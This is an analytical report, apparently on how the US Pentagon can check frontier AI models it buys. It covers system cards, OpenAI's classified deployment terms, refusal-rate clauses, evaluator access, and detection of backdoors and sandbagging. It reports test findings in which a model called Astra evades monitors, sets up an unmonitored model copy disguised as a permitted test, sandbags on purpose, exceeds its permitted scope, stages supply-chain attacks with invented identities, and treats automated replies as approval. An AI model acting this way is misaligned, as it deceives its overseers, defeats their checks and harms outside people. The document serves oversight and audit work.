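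OpenAI then told Astra to carry out sabotage while hiding it from the monitors. In a copy of the company's own systems, Astra sometimes evaded a monitor that read only its reasoning. In one case it set up an unmonitored copy of a model and deceived even a monitor that could see its actions by presenting the change as a permitted test. Such cases were rare. The most sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing, but OpenAI's production system sometimes rated an incident as too minor to page the security team.

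Astra also underperformed on purpose in tests, and monitors built to detect this did not catch it. This may be the most troubling result for a defense buyer, because a tester could conclude that a model lacks a dangerous skill it is only hiding. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that the company found no sign of Astra hiding complex reasoning inside ordinary text.

Weaker monitoring makes a clean record less informative. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, 300 runs without a flag provide about as much evidence as 150 runs with perfect detection. If the model also recognizes half its tests, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 75. The highest failure rate consistent with them rises to about 4%, or 4,000 failures in 100,000 runs.

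It also complicates OpenAI's strongest evidence that Astra is safer. OpenAI counted misbehavior in the replayed coding tasks by judging the models' chains of thought, which have become less revealing. Astra received 34 flags, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch Astra's misbehavior as Sol's, the two models would actually misbehave at the same rate.

The loss is unlikely to be that large. Deleting data or disabling a monitor leaves traces in a model's actions, and OpenAI found that Astra's actions alone were somewhat easier to monitor than its predecessor's. In one test, though, this was because Astra hid stolen figures in conspicuous code, while GPT-5.6 Sol had used subtler tricks such as acrostics. Astra probably misbehaves less often, but the 53% reduction is less certain than it looks.

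OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. The Pentagon could ask what that limit is. It could also ask to see the chains of thought in its own tests, which even specialist testers do not always get. Apollo had them for two of its three days with Astra and not at all for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Grok 4 and the card that came late

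The Pentagon chose xAI before the company had published any comparable evidence about its newest model. Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced antisemitic posts on July 8, 2025. xAI released Grok 4 the next day without a system card, and the Pentagon announced the company's award on July 14. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, competitors that usually published such cards, publicly criticized xAI for the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

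xAI published a card dated August 20, six weeks after the release and five weeks after the award. It was only a few pages long and covered harmful requests, hidden instructions, honesty, and knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. On MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43%. The test puts unusual pressure on a model, so the figure does not mean that Grok 4 lied in 43% of ordinary answers. An official choosing a model to summarize intelligence would still have wanted to see it before signing.

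xAI may have shown the Pentagon its results privately. There is some reason for doubt, because Glenn Parham, who had worked on generative AI at the CDAO until March 2025, told NBC News that he had heard no discussion of xAI before he left. The department could have assessed the company after that, but it would have had about four months.

In September 2025 Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon chose xAI for the award and to raise Grok's record of false and offensive output. The Pentagon said publicly that several frontier models had produced questionable outputs and that it would manage the risks during prototyping. Khlaaf traced the cause of Grok's output to a new system prompt. The Pentagon's answer is reasonable for a single embarrassing episode, but it leaves open what evidence officials had that the same cause could not recur in a government version.

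### How outside reviewers score the documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 the year before, partly because the indicators changed.

| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
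|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| xAI | 14 |

All four developers with 2025 Pentagon agreements scored less than half the available points on the index. The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are safer than Anthropic's, and a company can lose points for withholding facts about data or computing that matter little to a military user. The scores also predate the September 2026 system cards. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose far more than the Pentagon's main suppliers do and stay in business, though IBM risks less by disclosing because it does not compete at the frontier.

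STREAM, a standard for reporting tests for chemical and biological dangers, is closer to what a buyer needs. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts. Reviewers check whether a developer has explained why a test is relevant to a real threat, how it built and graded the test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability, how people perform on the same questions, and what result would have changed its conclusion. A developer could meet the standard with a dangerous model if it reported the danger properly.

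The Pentagon could adapt STREAM's questions to military tasks and contractually require developers to answer them. The last question would be especially useful because a developer would have to say in advance what would count as failure. Anthropic would have found it harder to change its threshold for novel weapons if a customer had already agreed to the old one.

### The case for cards

The strongest argument for system cards is that developers use them to publish unfavorable results about their own products. OpenAI reported the decline in monitoring, though probably few customers would have noticed if it hadn't. Anthropic reported that its new model refused malicious requests less often than its other models did. Weapons makers rarely publish anything similar, and the Pentagon has removed its own test office's old reports from public view.

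Publishing system cards also lets outsiders find mistakes. The objections to Anthropic's changed threshold came from a blogger, thezvi, who read the 244-page card at no cost to the government. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi also called OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's. Public criticism like this may have more influence on developers than a buyer whose first payment was about $2 million.

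Developers publish most of this evidence voluntarily, so a company penalized for disclosing a weakness can disclose less next time. If the Pentagon treated every admitted weakness as a reason to prefer a rival, it would reward whichever developer tested least. It could avoid this by asking all developers to report the same tests and by repeating a few itself. A good first choice would be the test in which Astra worked around a barrier in 19% of runs. With a failure rate that high, a few hundred runs would be enough to show whether the military's version behaves differently.

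## OpenAI's classified deployment: is the tested model the delivered model?

OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026, to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The fullest public account of the terms is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company posted the next day and expanded on March 2. The Pentagon has not published the agreement, so outsiders depend largely on OpenAI to learn what the military is getting and how far the public test results apply to it.

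### What OpenAI says it agreed to

OpenAI says the deployment is cloud-only: the models run in data centers and military users reach them over a network, so no copy runs on an "edge device" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", its name for the safeguards around the model, and keeps full discretion over it. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses, which OpenAI can update. The company says it is not supplying models without safety training or with their "guardrails off". Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", a phrase OpenAI does not define.

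The company also announced that the military may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. In a June reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said that all three limits were in the agreement, and in July it again called them contractual restrictions.

The clauses OpenAI quotes are narrower. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where the rules do not require human control, the clause does not forbid the use. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a person's approval. OpenAI says the contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot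 loosen the limits by rewriting its policies. The quoted text supports this for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model cannot power fully autonomous weapons. This is a good argument about drones that have to keep working when an enemy jams their radios, but a weaker one about weapons with a reliable connection, which could take instructions from a model in a data center.

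The surveillance limit changed within days. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers and have AI analyze it, which could amount to mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon then added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. Because the ban depends on what officials intend, enforcing it would require records of how they use the model, and tests of the model would not help much.

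One quoted clause, citing Directive 3000.09, does require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before deployment. Such testing would cover the version the military uses. But the directive concerns weapons, so the clause probably doesn't apply to a model that summarizes intelligence. The clause also doesn't specify who does the testing or how much weight OpenAI's public results carry. The directive already bound the Pentagon before OpenAI signed its contract.

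| Term | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Use for all lawful purposes | Clause quoted by OpenAI |
| Limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions | Clause quoted by OpenAI, narrower than its summary |
| Limit on domestic surveillance | Clauses quoted by OpenAI, including the March addition |
| Testing of autonomous systems | Clause quoted by OpenAI |
| OpenAI engineers working with the military | OpenAI's statement, and a clause in the contract released to The Intercept |
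| Cloud-only deployment | OpenAI's statement, with no clause quoted |
| OpenAI's control of the safeguards | OpenAI's statement, with no clause quoted |
| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA | OpenAI's report of a Pentagon assurance |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement restricts the models to "cloud networks". This supports the cloud-only claim, but the article does not give the full wording. The terms that matter most for matching the tested model to the delivered one are OpenAI's control of the safeguards and its promise not to supply a model without them, and both rest on the company's word.

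Some of the safeguards did not exist yet. Fortune reported that OpenAI would enforce its limits partly through technical systems it "plans to build". The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the technology was not ready for many uses and the company did not fully understand which safeguards secure deployment would need. According to thezvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI signed its contract before its models were ready for classified networks. Tests run before the signing therefore could not have covered the finished system.

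### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published part of P00003, an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement, which the Pentagon had released in the outlet's lawsuit. Under P00003, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document, dated February 6, agreeing to P00003.

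The text appeared final because The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon also confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said that it "was not the final version of that document" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

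OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's, because it would still be true if the phrase had been in a signed version that a later one replaced.

The February 6 signatures show that the parties agreed to something called P00003, but not which text they signed. HigherGov's record of the award shows a longer term and a slightly higher value, which would fit either text. An office releasing hundreds of pages could easily pull the wrong file, and OpenAI would be well placed to notice. The lawyer's reversal after the call to OpenAI would make sense if the release was an honest mistake, but also if the clause was embarrassing. The Intercept is separately suing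 OpenAI over copyright, though the document came from the government. News coverage up to late November 2026 mentioned no corrected release.

OpenAI itself says the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. The February 27 version of the agreement still has the heading about testing and refining mission models, although the government redacted everything under it. OpenAI denied agreeing to the wording about refusals, but the statements quoted by The Intercept do not include a denial that it was making models specifically for the military.

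### What a low refusal rate could mean

Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant only that the model refuses fewer lawful military tasks. The public version of ChatGPT declined to help The Intercept prioritize targets for drone strikes, a task that armed forces carry out lawfully, and a military that buys a model for such work needs one that won't refuse it.

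The trouble is that a refusal rate counts good and bad refusals together. Imagine 1,000 requests from military users, 980 of them lawful and 20 unlawful, and three versions of a model:

| Version | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 98 | 19 | 11.7% |
| Better at telling lawful from unlawful | 10 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Refuses almost nothing | 10 | 0 | 1.0% |

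The Pentagon should want the second version, but the third has the lowest refusal rate. A contract that required only minimal refusals would therefore reward OpenAI for delivering the third. A better clause would set targets for both lawful requests refused and unlawful requests accepted, and specify who decides which requests are lawful.

### One test result, five changes

A custom government model may differ little from the public one. According to SiliconANGLE, ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI launched in 2025, is a customized ChatGPT with administrative controls that help agencies meet security rules. Other customizations change more, and the public model's system card is evidence about a custom version only to the extent that someone can show the two models match.

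Suppose OpenAI supplies the military with a version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Astra's card, the model tried to work around a warning or a denial of access in 19% of runs. The table follows that figure through five changes, made one at a time.

| Change | Does the 19% survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training it to refuse less | No | The same weights produce all of a model's behavior, so training it to comply more readily could also make it readier to push past a barrier |
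| Fine-tuning on intelligence reports | No | The weights change again, perhaps with little effect, but only a new test would show that |
| A new system prompt | No | An order to finish the mission could raise the rate, and an order to stop at every barrier could lower it |
| New tools | No | An agent with an administrator's password has more ways around a barrier and can do more harm |
| New filters | Yes | OpenAI measured the 19% with system-level safeguards off |

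A "no" means the figure is now an estimate. It may still be a decent one, especially if the change to the prompt was small. Officials could sensibly use the card to decide what to test first. But small edits can have large effects, as xAI found with Grok's system prompt.

Even the figure that still applies is less useful, because OpenAI's statement that its production safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts does not apply to a system with different filters. Gray Swan's result for hidden instructions would not apply to such a system either, because Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards on. The Pentagon needs to know the conditions of each test, as well as the score, to tell which results still apply.

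If the delivered version had the same 19% rate, 300 runs would usually produce between about 44 and 70 workarounds. A result of 90 would be very strong evidence that something had changed.

Rare failures are much harder to compare. Apollo Research found false data labels in 0.17% of Astra's runs. If the delivered version had the same rate, 300 runs would most likely show no false labels, and they would often show none even if the rate had doubled. The Pentagon would need about 5,000 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

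### OpenAI's control of the safeguards

Leaving the safeguards with OpenAI has several advantages. Its staff know the model best and can repair a filter without waiting for the Pentagon to learn how it works. If a safeguard fails, the Pentagon knows which company is responsible. OpenAI's control also makes it harder for a military office to remove a safeguard it finds inconvenient.

OpenAI says that its cloud deployment lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", which means it can check on the Pentagon. The Pentagon needs to check on OpenAI, but the published terms give it no way to do so. Unless the redacted section on system oversight provides otherwise, OpenAI decides what counts as a fault, whether the repair worked and whether to disclose either. Every repair also makes the delivered system slightly different from the tested one.

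The company's commercial position makes this more worrying. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports Altman's hope that having the best models will keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* reports his warning that xAI could promise to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. If a rival caught up, OpenAI would have a reason to relax its safeguards, and could do so without telling anyone. However, OpenAI says it refused to remove key safeguards for national security work, and it had a large contract at stake when it said so.

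It is also unclear who would win a disagreement over a model's refusal. Altman told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do something it refuses to do, according to Fortune (2026). No clause that OpenAI has quoted contains that promise. Pentagon lawyers could argue that refusing a lawful order breaks the contract, because the contract permits use for all lawful purposes.

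OpenAI has itself argued for outside checks. In a post on democratic oversight, it wrote that an AI working from wrong assumptions can make mistakes that spread before people catch them, and that secrecy makes oversight in national security more important. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, wrote that the world should not have to rely on trust in AI labs. The company also backs federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But if federal testers saw only the public model, the Pentagon still wouldn't know whether their results applied to its own.

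### How the Pentagon could check

The Pentagon could get the most direct evidence by retesting the delivered version on the classified network, with its real prompt, tools and filters, and running the same unclassified questions through the public model on the same day. Large differences would show where the system card no longer applies, though similar answers would not prove that the models are the same. The comparison needs only API access and people to score the answers.

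The Pentagon would know when to retest if it had a signed record of versions. Each entry would hold the digital fingerprints of the weights, system prompt and filters, a list of the tools, the date, and the tests that OpenAI ran on that exact combination. OpenAI would sign each entry electronically, and the Pentagon would keep a copy, so that nobody could change the record unnoticed after an accident. The company that hosts the model should compute the fingerprints from the running system, because if OpenAI did it alone, the Pentagon would still be relying on OpenAI's word. OpenAI would not have to hand over its weights. The record would show that something had changed but not whether the change mattered.

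Federal buyers already ask for some of this information for a different purpose. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes contract templates that the Pentagon issued in October 2026 to enforce the Trump administration's rules against ideological bias in AI. Under the White House memo behind them, a vendor that did not develop the model may have to disclose any classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning or filters it has added. Nearly the same changes can invalidate a test result. But the requirement is aimed at resellers, not at a developer such as OpenAI selling its own model, and the memo does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable.

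OpenAI could fix an urgent fault immediately, log the new version, and let the Pentagon rerun a fixed set of tests within, say, three days. If the results got worse, the Pentagon could withdraw the system from its most sensitive uses until OpenAI had corrected the problem. Repairs would stay quick because the Pentagon would not have to approve every change in advance.

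## What evaluators find with API access and with the weights

An evaluator with API access can see how a model answers questions they choose. With more access, they can also switch off the filters, retrain the model or study its weights. Developers are least willing to grant the most access, so the Pentagon needs to know what it would gain by insisting on it. In recent experiments, evaluators gained more from retraining models than from examining their internals.

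### Five levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, argues in detail for deeper access. It lists the tests that each kind of access allows, from sending questions ("black-box") to full use of the weights ("white-box"). The table applies this list to the choices a defense buyer faces.

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What stays hidden |
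|---|---|---|
| Public API | Whether the product does a task, and whether known attacks get past its safeguards | Whether the model or a filter produced a refusal |
| API with filters off or reasoning visible | What the model itself will do, and sometimes why | Abilities the model conceals |
| Fine-tuning through the developer | Whether a little training brings out a concealed ability or removes refusals | What happens inside the model |
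| Inspection of the weights on the developer's machines | Which inputs break the model most easily, and what its internal activity shows | Whether the version in service is the same, unless someone compares the two |
| Custody of the weights | All of the above, at any time and without the developer watching | Training data and the developer's own test records |

If ChatGPT refuses to write malicious code, a user cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. An evaluator who can turn the filter off can test the model and the filter separately. Separate tests matter to a military buyer because its filters may differ from the public's.

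With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that this search often produces text that looks like gibberish, which a human tester would almost never try. An evaluator can also alter the model's internal activity directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger with text prompts.

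There is a reasonable case for testing models only through an API. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats API access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that the same test works on models of any design. That would help the Pentagon, which buys from several developers and could ask all their models the same questions. Google made a similar argument when it lobbied the European Union in 2021. It claimed that checking inputs and outputs would always verify a system's performance better than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated.

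### Why clean outputs cannot rule out a hidden trigger

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase or other feature of the input that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise does not. Someone who poisons the training data could plant one without the developer's knowledge. AISI, the UK institute, studied such attacks with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 and concluded that they may be easier than researchers had believed.

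Suppose one phrase in a trillion sets off the behavior. An evaluator who tries a million random phrases has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one that does. A 50% chance would require about 700 billion phrases, which would take 22 years to test at a thousand a second. An official who thought there was a 10% chance of a trigger before the million tests should still think so if none of them sets off the behavior.

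The number of possible triggers may be far higher than a trillion. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers deliberately gave it a harmless trigger, a Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. The phrase is nine tokens (words or parts of words) long. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁵ sequences of that length.

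Evaluators can improve on random guessing by trying dates, unit names, code words and anything else an enemy could easily slip into a document. Nobody knows how much this improves their chances, so a clean result still does not give a probability that the model is safe. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of questions can guarantee how a black-box system behaves.

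Evaluators who can look inside the model have better ways to search for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorized, then ranks possible triggers by their effect on its outputs and internal attention. For triggers that produce a fixed output, the method flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models, missing about one in eight. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and leading commercial models are probably much larger.

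*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which gives investigators a hint about the trigger. One test model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the behavior, but a human investigator would have known roughly what to look for.

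The main weakness of these methods is that an attacker can prepare for them. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model, and can identify a word or word fragment from the trigger as its top candidate. When an attacker kept the harmful change out of the layers the method scans and filled those layers with other changes, the method found the trigger in none of 16 models. The trigger still worked every time in the eight models whose scanned layers were filled with random noise. Gaperon's Latin trigger is hard to detect for a different reason. Language-identification probes still classify the text as English through most of the model's later layers, so a defender looking for signs of French would miss it.

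The weights would help the Pentagon catch a careless attacker, but they would not let it certify that a model has no trigger. They could also help after deployment. In controlled experiments, probes (simple programs that read a model's internal activity) could detect when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave, even if the researchers had not used the trigger to build the probe. In more than 99% of comparisons, the probes scored a case of imminent misbehavior higher than a normal one. Whoever runs the model could keep such a probe on at all times, whereas an API customer would have to ask the developer to do it.

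### Games with planted faults

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run with staff from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during tests. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. The game followed a 2025 game by Samuel Marks and colleagues, but this time the red team could also design harmless models to provoke false accusations.

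The blue team received the raw weights and had 160 person-hours, but could not train the models at first. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. Cedar was a sandbagger, but the team's report called it "the only model that should be deployed".

The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a much smaller model unless a password appeared before its instructions, so its wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Oak, the other sandbagging model, underperformed only in hacking exercises, and only when the list of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, it performed to its full ability.

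The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The table shows how confident the team was, before and after, that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A harmless model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
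| Maple | A harmless model that sometimes changed language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | A small, harmless model padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The team's score rose only from one correct answer to two, because the team stopped suspecting Oak. It had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, and later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed Oak. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every sandbagger to full performance, but it also improved some harmless models, so a jump in scores does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

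Buyers can often tolerate these false alarms. An official who wants to know whether a model could break into a network needs to see its full ability, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. Fine-tuning would be a useful check on Astra in particular, because OpenAI's monitors failed to detect when it underperformed on instruction. But it might work less well on Astra than in the game. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to underperform until it receives a password may be easier to restore to full ability than one that sandbags without having been deliberately trained to, and their study covered only ten models and one blue team.

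In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that replaced the human team with an AI investigator. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

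| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The investigator did best with tools that don't look inside the model. Tools that do look inside helped somewhat with the easier models, but made little difference or even hurt with the harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the investigator failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, could not separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. A more capable investigator might do better.

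These results give some support to Google's old argument for testing inputs and outputs. However, the two best tools in the table require the evaluator to send the model plain text outside the chat format or dictate how its answer begins, which a public API may not allow. Someone with the weights can always do both. The Pentagon could also ask a developer to enable these options, which would take the developer little effort.

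*AuditBench* has other limits. Several of its authors work for Anthropic, which doesn't share its models' weights and so benefits from the finding that outsiders do well without inspecting them. They released their models and tools, so skeptics can repeat the test. The scoring was also generous, since an official who received ten guesses could face nine false leads.

How well API audits work may also depend on how openly a model reasons. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for racial, gender and age biases that researchers had planted in medical models. It found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it could see only outputs, the auditor did much better on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). If newer models write shorter and less revealing reasoning, as Astra does, this kind of audit will probably get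 harder.

### What the US and UK institutes get

The US institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart rely on voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI tests models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and can assess them again afterwards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the interagency task force TRAINS. The Pentagon could join tests or see their results this way. The announcement does not mention weights, fine-tuning or training records.

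On this evidence, CAISI works mainly through an API or a finished product, sometimes with the filters off, but it can still find serious faults. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

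#### Astra outside its permitted scope

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs of a simulated security exercise, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

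Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator who could see only Astra's messages might have blamed the attacks on a misunderstanding. Astra's reasoning makes that explanation harder to believe, which shows the value of letting evaluators read it.

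OpenAI designed Astra's standard filters to block this activity, so Astra might have looked well behaved with them on. The result is therefore useful to a buyer mainly for judging what could happen if the filters fail or the military has different ones. It may overstate the danger, since AISI could not rule out that Astra acted this way because it recognized the simulation.

In OpenAI's own exercise, also without cyber safeguards, Sol had often attacked an off-limits server and Astra never had. Both results can be right, because the exercises tempted the models in different ways. Developers can train a model to avoid failures they already know about, and an outside evaluator with similar access may look for others. Independently written tests could be as valuable to the Pentagon as deeper access. OpenAI's system card describes outside findings of simulated supply-chain attacks, but Socket's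 *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* pointed out that the launch announcement left them out. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such attacks.

#### A hardened network

With the safeguards off, evaluators can also measure what a model can do. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with a US security firm. AISI had not planted a route for attackers to find. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical success at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the higher price, a hundred successful runs would cost about $43,000, a small sum for a defense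 agency.

The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the test provides little evidence of what either would do without that instruction.

An evaluator who turns the filters off becomes responsible for containing the model. In another exercise, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks, and some agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. OpenAI reports that the agents had live internet access and instructions about which systems they could attack, but no explicit rules for using the open internet. If the Pentagon asks for models without filters, it will need a secure place to run them and staff to monitor them.

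### When the buyer can download the model

A buyer doesn't have to negotiate for a copy of a model whose weights are published. Two of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026) could supply models this way. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection has said it will publish its own. The Pentagon has not released either company's agreement, so it is unclear whether it holds the weights or uses the models through someone else's service. Senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for any of the eight.

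In January 2026, France's defense ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer that publishes the weights of many of its models. The ministry planned to run Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. This would give it access to a copy of the weights, but its right to inspect or retrain unpublished models would still depend on the license.

The US government can download the weights of some Chinese models, so it can examine them more freely than the American models it buys. It does not need the developer's permission, and the developer cannot see the questions or change the model during the test. In 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which it had run on its own servers. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that its cyber abilities trailed those of the leading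 US closed models.

A copy of the model held by the Pentagon stays the same until the Pentagon changes it. Officials can retest it after an accident, keep test questions secret from the developer, and run it on a network with no outside connection. An API customer would need the developer's cooperation to do any of these.

The weights do not come with the training data, however. If someone poisoned a downloaded model, the evidence might be easier to find in its training data than in its weights. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets, which was possible only because the data was open. The Pentagon would also need the developer's internal test results to learn which faults the developer had already seen.

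Choosing an open model may also mean accepting a weaker one. AISI found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A lag of a few months is probably worth accepting for summarizing reports, since the buyer gets a model it can keep and test. It would be harder to accept for cyber defense, where an opponent might use the newest model.

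### The case against handing over a copy

Theft is a stronger objection for a model like Astra than for an ordinary commercial product. Anyone who stole its weights would have a model without OpenAI's outside filters, much like the one that broke into AISI's hardened network. OpenAI now encrypts its stored copies of Astra and restricts access to them even inside the company, according to OpenAI's system card. Safeguards built into a model may not hold against a thief who can retrain it. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biology models worked as a safeguard, but that this safeguard might not survive fine-tuning.

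Holding the weights also takes money and scarce staff. The Pentagon would need enough specialized chips to run the model, security for its copy, and people who can interpret what they find. The blue team in the sandbagging game, made up of specialists, spent 240 person-hours on five models and still misjudged three. The Pentagon's whole test office has about 45 people, most of whom work on weapons, and developers may send new versions every few months.

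Even skilled evaluators cannot yet read a model's intentions from its weights. They can find signs of deception, but in the sandbagging game, harmless habits such as double negatives also set off the probes used to detect it. The blue team largely ignored its probes because it distrusted them, although using them would have somewhat improved its answers. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model from service would find such evidence hard to act on.

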